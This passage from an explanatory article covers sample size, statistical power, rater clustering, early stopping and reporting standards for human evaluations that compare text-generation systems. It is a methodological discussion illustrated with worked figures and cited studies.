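| 100 | 3 | 3 | 300 | 6.7 points |

With 100 pairs, going from 10 to 100 votes per pair takes 9,000 more votes and reduces the standard error by less than half a point. More votes on the same pairs can't bring it below 2.4 points, because the variance due to the texts stays at 0.06/100. One vote on each of 1,000 pairs gives a more precise result than 100 votes on each of 100 pairs. Three raters who judge everything give a less precise result than ten raters who supply a third as many votes in total.

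Judd and colleagues show that the same limit applies to a study's *power*, its chance of finding a significant difference when a real one of a given size exists. In one of their examples, the items people judge account for 30% of the variance. By their formula, a study with only eight items then has at most about a 20% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, however many people take part.

### How small a lead a study can detect

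The usual target is 80% power with a 5% risk of a false positive. If A's true win rate is $p$, the number of independent comparisons needed to distinguish it from 50% is about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

For a win rate of 60%, the numerator is 1.39 and the denominator 0.1, which gives 194 comparisons.

| A's true win rate | Comparisons for 80% power | Comparisons for 90% power |
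|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | 62 |
| 60% | 194 | 259 |
| 55% | 783 | 1,047 |
| 52% | 4,904 | 6,563 |

Halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of votes needed. These figures exclude ties, so if raters call 20% of pairs a tie, collecting 194 votes for a winner takes about 243 comparisons.

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, checked how large the leads are in practice. Among 34 pairs of chatbots with at least 200 votes each on Chatbot Arena, half had a winner with more than about 82% of the votes, a lead that 26 votes could detect with 90% power. But six pairs were within 10 points of an even split, and these typically needed about 500 votes. The chatbots are old, but the arithmetic is the same for newer ones. An evaluator who compares a system with its own previous version should expect a small lead.

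Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 votes to estimate the lead and, from it, the sample size. In Lee's example, a system wins 56% of 50 votes, which implies that 731 votes are needed. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 70%. If the true win rate is 70%, 66 votes would be enough, but if it is 50%, no number would be, because there is no lead to detect. A pilot this small can rule out a very large lead, but it can't set the sample size. It is safer to base the sample size on a lead that would matter, such as the smallest one that would justify switching systems.

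Likert studies have often been too small as well. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) examined comparisons from 41 papers at a 2019 conference and found that 69% used 100 items or fewer. In its simulations, which let both texts and raters vary, three raters and 100 items were often too few. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) estimated that the power to detect a small difference between summarizers was about 0.20 with 100 texts and about 0.50 with 500.

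A non-significant result doesn't show that two systems are equally good. If system A wins 55 of 100 votes against system B, the 95% confidence interval for A's win rate runs from about 45% to 65%, so A could be well ahead or somewhat behind.

### When one rater judges many pairs

The figure of 194 assumes that a different person casts each vote. If each rater judges $b$ pairs, the votes are not independent, and the evaluator has to multiply the sample size by

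$$1 + (b - 1)\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the share of a vote's variance that comes from the rater. In the example, $\rho$ is 0.01/0.24, or about 0.04. With ten pairs per rater, the 194 comparisons become 267. Twenty raters would need 313 pairs between them, and ten raters would need 970. With eight raters or fewer, no number of pairs is enough, because the rater part alone is already too large. The true requirements are somewhat higher still, because a small group of raters gives a poor estimate of how much raters differ.

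Standard significance tests don't account for this problem. Steen and Markert simulated studies of two equally good summarizers, using the variation they had found among their own raters. Each simulated study had 100 documents and three judgements per summary. A t-test at the 5% level should find a false difference in 5% of studies. When the same three raters judged everything, it found one in about 40%. With 60 raters, it still found one in about 8%.

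The three-rater study in the last row of the table shows how this happens. Its true standard error is 6.7 points, but a test that treats the 300 votes as independent uses 2.9. Any lead above 5.7 points then counts as significant, and two equally good systems will show a lead that large about 40% of the time.

One of the two solutions Steen and Markert recommend is a mixed-effects model, which estimates how much raters and documents vary and accounts for this when testing the difference between systems. The model must let raters differ in which system they prefer as well as in how strict they are. An ordinal model that corrects only for strictness misses the variation that causes the false positives.

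The other solution is to divide the study into independent blocks. Their own study had 20 blocks, each with five articles and three raters who worked on no other block. The evaluator averages the difference between systems within each block and applies an ordinary test to the 20 averages. The blocks have to be planned in advance, because a crowdsourcing task that lets people judge as many texts as they like won't produce separate blocks.

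Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, found a similar problem in ratings of toxic comments, where the same group of people rated all 20 comments in a batch. Accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed for a significant result from 500 to 2,500 on several measures. They tried only a few sample sizes, so the true increase could be anywhere from two-fold to ten-fold.

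### One judgement each on more texts

With a fixed budget, an evaluator can collect three judgements on each of 100 texts or one on each of 300. Steen and Markert compared the two designs by sampling smaller studies from their data. Collecting one judgement per summary gave results at least as close to the full study's as collecting several, and usually closer. This design also had more statistical power in their simulations, especially when the budget was small.

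Khashabi, Stanovsky and colleagues (2021), in *GENIE: Toward Reproducible and Standardized Human Evaluation for Text Generation*, tested the same choice on 360 answers that a language model gave to science questions. Three crowdworkers judged each answer. The researchers ran one version of the study with a yes-or-no question and another with a 5-point scale, and repeated each on three weekdays. From these data, they simulated cheaper studies with either three labels on a third of the answers or one label on every answer.

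Collecting one label per answer reduced the variation in the system's score, whichever scale the workers used and however the researchers combined the labels. It made little difference whether workers used a 5-point scale or answered a yes-or-no question, or whether the researchers averaged the labels or took a majority vote. The experiment used only one system and answers that are mostly right or wrong. Raters may differ more in their tastes in stories, but by the formula, one vote per pair is still better as long as the extra pairs don't reduce the number of raters.

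With only one judgement per text, the evaluator can't find careless raters by comparing them with others. Khashabi and colleagues dealt with this by mixing in test questions, some shown with a correct answer and others with an answer to a different question. In a translation evaluation, test questions like these identified 5 of 88 workers as unreliable. For stories, the pairs with an obvious answer that are used to screen applicants can also be used to check raters during the main task. The evaluator can also give 50 pairs to three raters each, enough for a rough estimate of agreement, and collect single votes on the rest.

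### When a text needs several judgements

The unanimity rule conflicts with this advice because it requires several votes on every pair. If three raters each pick the better story 70% of the time, for example, and are unanimous on only 37% of pairs, the evaluator must collect 1,575 votes on 525 pairs to get 194 unanimous pairs.

Comparing this with 194 single votes puts the unanimity rule at a slight disadvantage, because the rule exaggerates the winner's lead. Under the same assumptions, a 60% win rate among unanimous pairs corresponds to only 54.7% of all votes. Detecting that smaller lead takes about 890 pairs with one vote each. The unanimity rule therefore needs fewer stories but over 75% more votes. Stories from a language model usually cost far less than the time people spend reading them, so single votes are the better choice for comparing systems.

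Several votes are still right when each text needs a dependable verdict of its own. Rearranging the formula for the reliability of an average gives the number of ratings that each text needs:

$$k = \frac{\rho_k}{1 - \rho_k} \times \frac{1 - \rho_1}{\rho_1}$$

Here $\rho_1$ is the reliability of one rating and $\rho_k$ is the target. If one rating has a reliability of 0.2, it takes 12 ratings for their average to reach 0.75. *PainterBench* (2026), a test in which language models make drawings, uses this calculation. Its pilot covered only 30 drawings, so it plans for the low end of the likely range of reliability and collects 12 ratings per drawing.

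Collecting several judgements per text also makes sense when the disagreement between raters is itself of interest, which explains some research that seems to contradict the advice to collect only one. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated comparisons of two models on tasks such as judging whether a comment is toxic. For every dataset, about 1,000 ratings in total were enough on at least one measure, nearly always with more than ten ratings per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that even 100 responses per item could be worthwhile.

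But these studies test how well a model reproduces human answers, including, in some cases, how those answers are divided. Measuring a 70–30 split on one comment takes many people. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a summary of the work by two of the researchers, recommends more raters per item for capturing the range of opinion, and more items for checking whether a model matches the majority. An evaluator who wants to know which system writes better stories needs only the average preference.

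### Whether a repeat would give the same ranking

With many systems, the evaluator also wants to know whether they would get the same overall ranking if the study were repeated. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) propose measuring this by the *stable ranking probability*, the share of repeats in which every significant difference from the original study keeps its direction. For example, if a study finds A significantly better than B and C significantly better than D, a repeat counts only if A again scores higher than B and C again scores higher than D.

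The differences don't have to be significant again in a repeat of the evaluation. If A truly wins 60% of votes, a repeat with 194 independent pairs will put A ahead almost every time, but the lead will be significant only 80% of the time. With ten such independent differences, all ten would be significant again in only 11% of repeats.

Under this measure, a study too small to find any significant differences counts as perfectly stable, because it has no findings that a repeat could contradict. An evaluator should therefore report the number of significant differences alongside the probability. Riley and colleagues also note that a stable ranking can still be biased.

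They used the measure to compare ways of assigning work to raters. Professional translators had marked errors in translations of 181 documents by 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems, with three translators per document. The researchers drew many smaller studies from these data. The largest gain came from having the same rater judge every system's translation of a document. For English–German, this roughly doubled the stable ranking probability compared with assigning translations to raters without regard to document or system. Likewise, the same rater should score both A's and B's stories for a given prompt.

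One rating per translation was again better than two ratings on half as many documents. Riley and colleagues also recommend dividing the work equally among raters, but the evidence is mixed. Equal shares made the English–German ranking more stable but the English–Chinese ranking less stable, which Riley and colleagues attribute to unusually noisy judgements of single documents. Normalising each rater's scores helped most when the work was badly distributed. All the raters were experienced professionals, so crowdworkers might need different arrangements.

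### Stopping early

Ordinary significance tests aren't valid when an evaluator who doesn't know how large the lead is keeps collecting votes until the winner is clear. Someone who tests at the 5% level after every 20 votes, up to 200, and stops at the first significant result will declare a winner between two equal systems about 19% of the time.

The simplest remedy is to plan a few looks at the data and use a stricter significance level for each. Five equally spaced looks at the 1.6% level keep the overall risk at about 5%. To check after every vote, the evaluator can keep a running total of evidence that works like a series of bets. The total starts at 1. Each vote for A multiplies it by $1 + \lambda$, and each vote for B by $1 - \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the share of the total staked on A. If the systems are equal, these bets gain nothing on average, and the chance that the total ever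 reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests how well models read financial charts, uses this rule and keeps a second total for bets on B. To limit the overall risk to 5%, the evaluator stops when either total reaches 40.

With $\lambda$ at 0.2 and a true win rate of 60%, this takes about 190 votes on average, though one study might stop after 80 and another might need more than 400. With a true win rate of 55%, bets of that size no longer tend to build up evidence, and the study may never finish. The evaluator can adjust the bets as votes arrive, as long as each bet depends only on earlier votes.

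A rule that allows stopping at any time can make it harder to tell systems apart. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), such a rule left five of nine neighbouring pairs on a leaderboard undecided, compared with four under a single test. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten evaluations, warns that comparing close systems may still take almost all the planned data.

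Thorleiksdóttir, Renggli and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons*, tried early stopping with human raters. Crowdworkers chose the more natural of two machine-written sentences, with ten workers for each of 500 pairs. The researchers resampled these votes and stopped once one system's share of $n$ results exceeded

$$0.5 + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

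where $\delta$ is the accepted risk of error. At a risk of 1%, a system with 60% of the votes needs 231 of them. For two systems of similar quality, the average number of votes before stopping was:

| Votes per pair | First day | Second day |
|---|---|---|
| One | 273 | 187 |
| Two, plus a third to settle disagreements | 327 | 240 |
| Five, majority decides | 452 | 357 |
| Seven, majority decides | 501 | 509 |

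One vote per pair needed the fewest judgements on both days, although 5% of runs on the first day used all 500 pairs without reaching a decision. The formula guarantees the 1% risk only for a single check, but the researchers checked repeatedly. The strict threshold, equivalent to a lead of about three standard errors, partly offsets the added risk.

The evaluator can instead stop at a chosen precision, for example when the interval around the win rate is narrower than 10 percentage points. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a Bayesian version, which assumes that the items come from a well-defined population and appear in random order. Crowdsourcing can violate these assumptions even if the prompts are in random order, because a study that stops on its first day includes only that day's workers. The evaluator should therefore spread the work over several days from the start. If each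 rater judges several pairs, the evaluator should update the evidence once per rater, using that person's complete set of votes, because votes from the same person are not independent.

### What a report must state

Many published evaluations leave out the information readers need to check the calculations above. Of the 95 summary evaluations that Steen and Markert surveyed, only 26 fully described how the work was divided among raters. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites a survey in which 23% of papers on text generation reported a significance test. By contrast, *JUDGEBERT* (2025), a paper on legal language, includes a completed checklist that reports the number of raters (five) and a power of only 0.33 for comparing its two best automatic measures. With power that low, finding no difference between the measures would have meant little.

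A report on a human evaluation should state:

- which versions and settings of the systems produced the texts, how the researchers chose the prompts, and whether they shortened or selected any texts
- the exact question, scale labels and instructions, how many texts appeared on screen, how the order was randomised, and whether raters could declare a tie
- how the researchers found the raters, and the raters' qualifications, countries, command of the language, training and pay
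- the number of prompts, the total number of raters, the number of judgements per text or pair, and the smallest and largest number that any one rater made
- the rule for excluding raters, when the researchers set it, and the results with and without the excluded raters
- the smallest difference that the study was designed to detect, its power to detect it, and the rule for ending data collection
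- each system's share of all votes or average score, with a confidence interval, and the number of ties and split votes
- the statistical test or model, and how it allows for raters who judged several texts and for texts with several judgements
- percentage agreement and a chance-corrected coefficient, and whether the coefficient describes one rater or an average of several
- where to find the individual judgements, with an anonymous code for each rater so that others can redo the analysis
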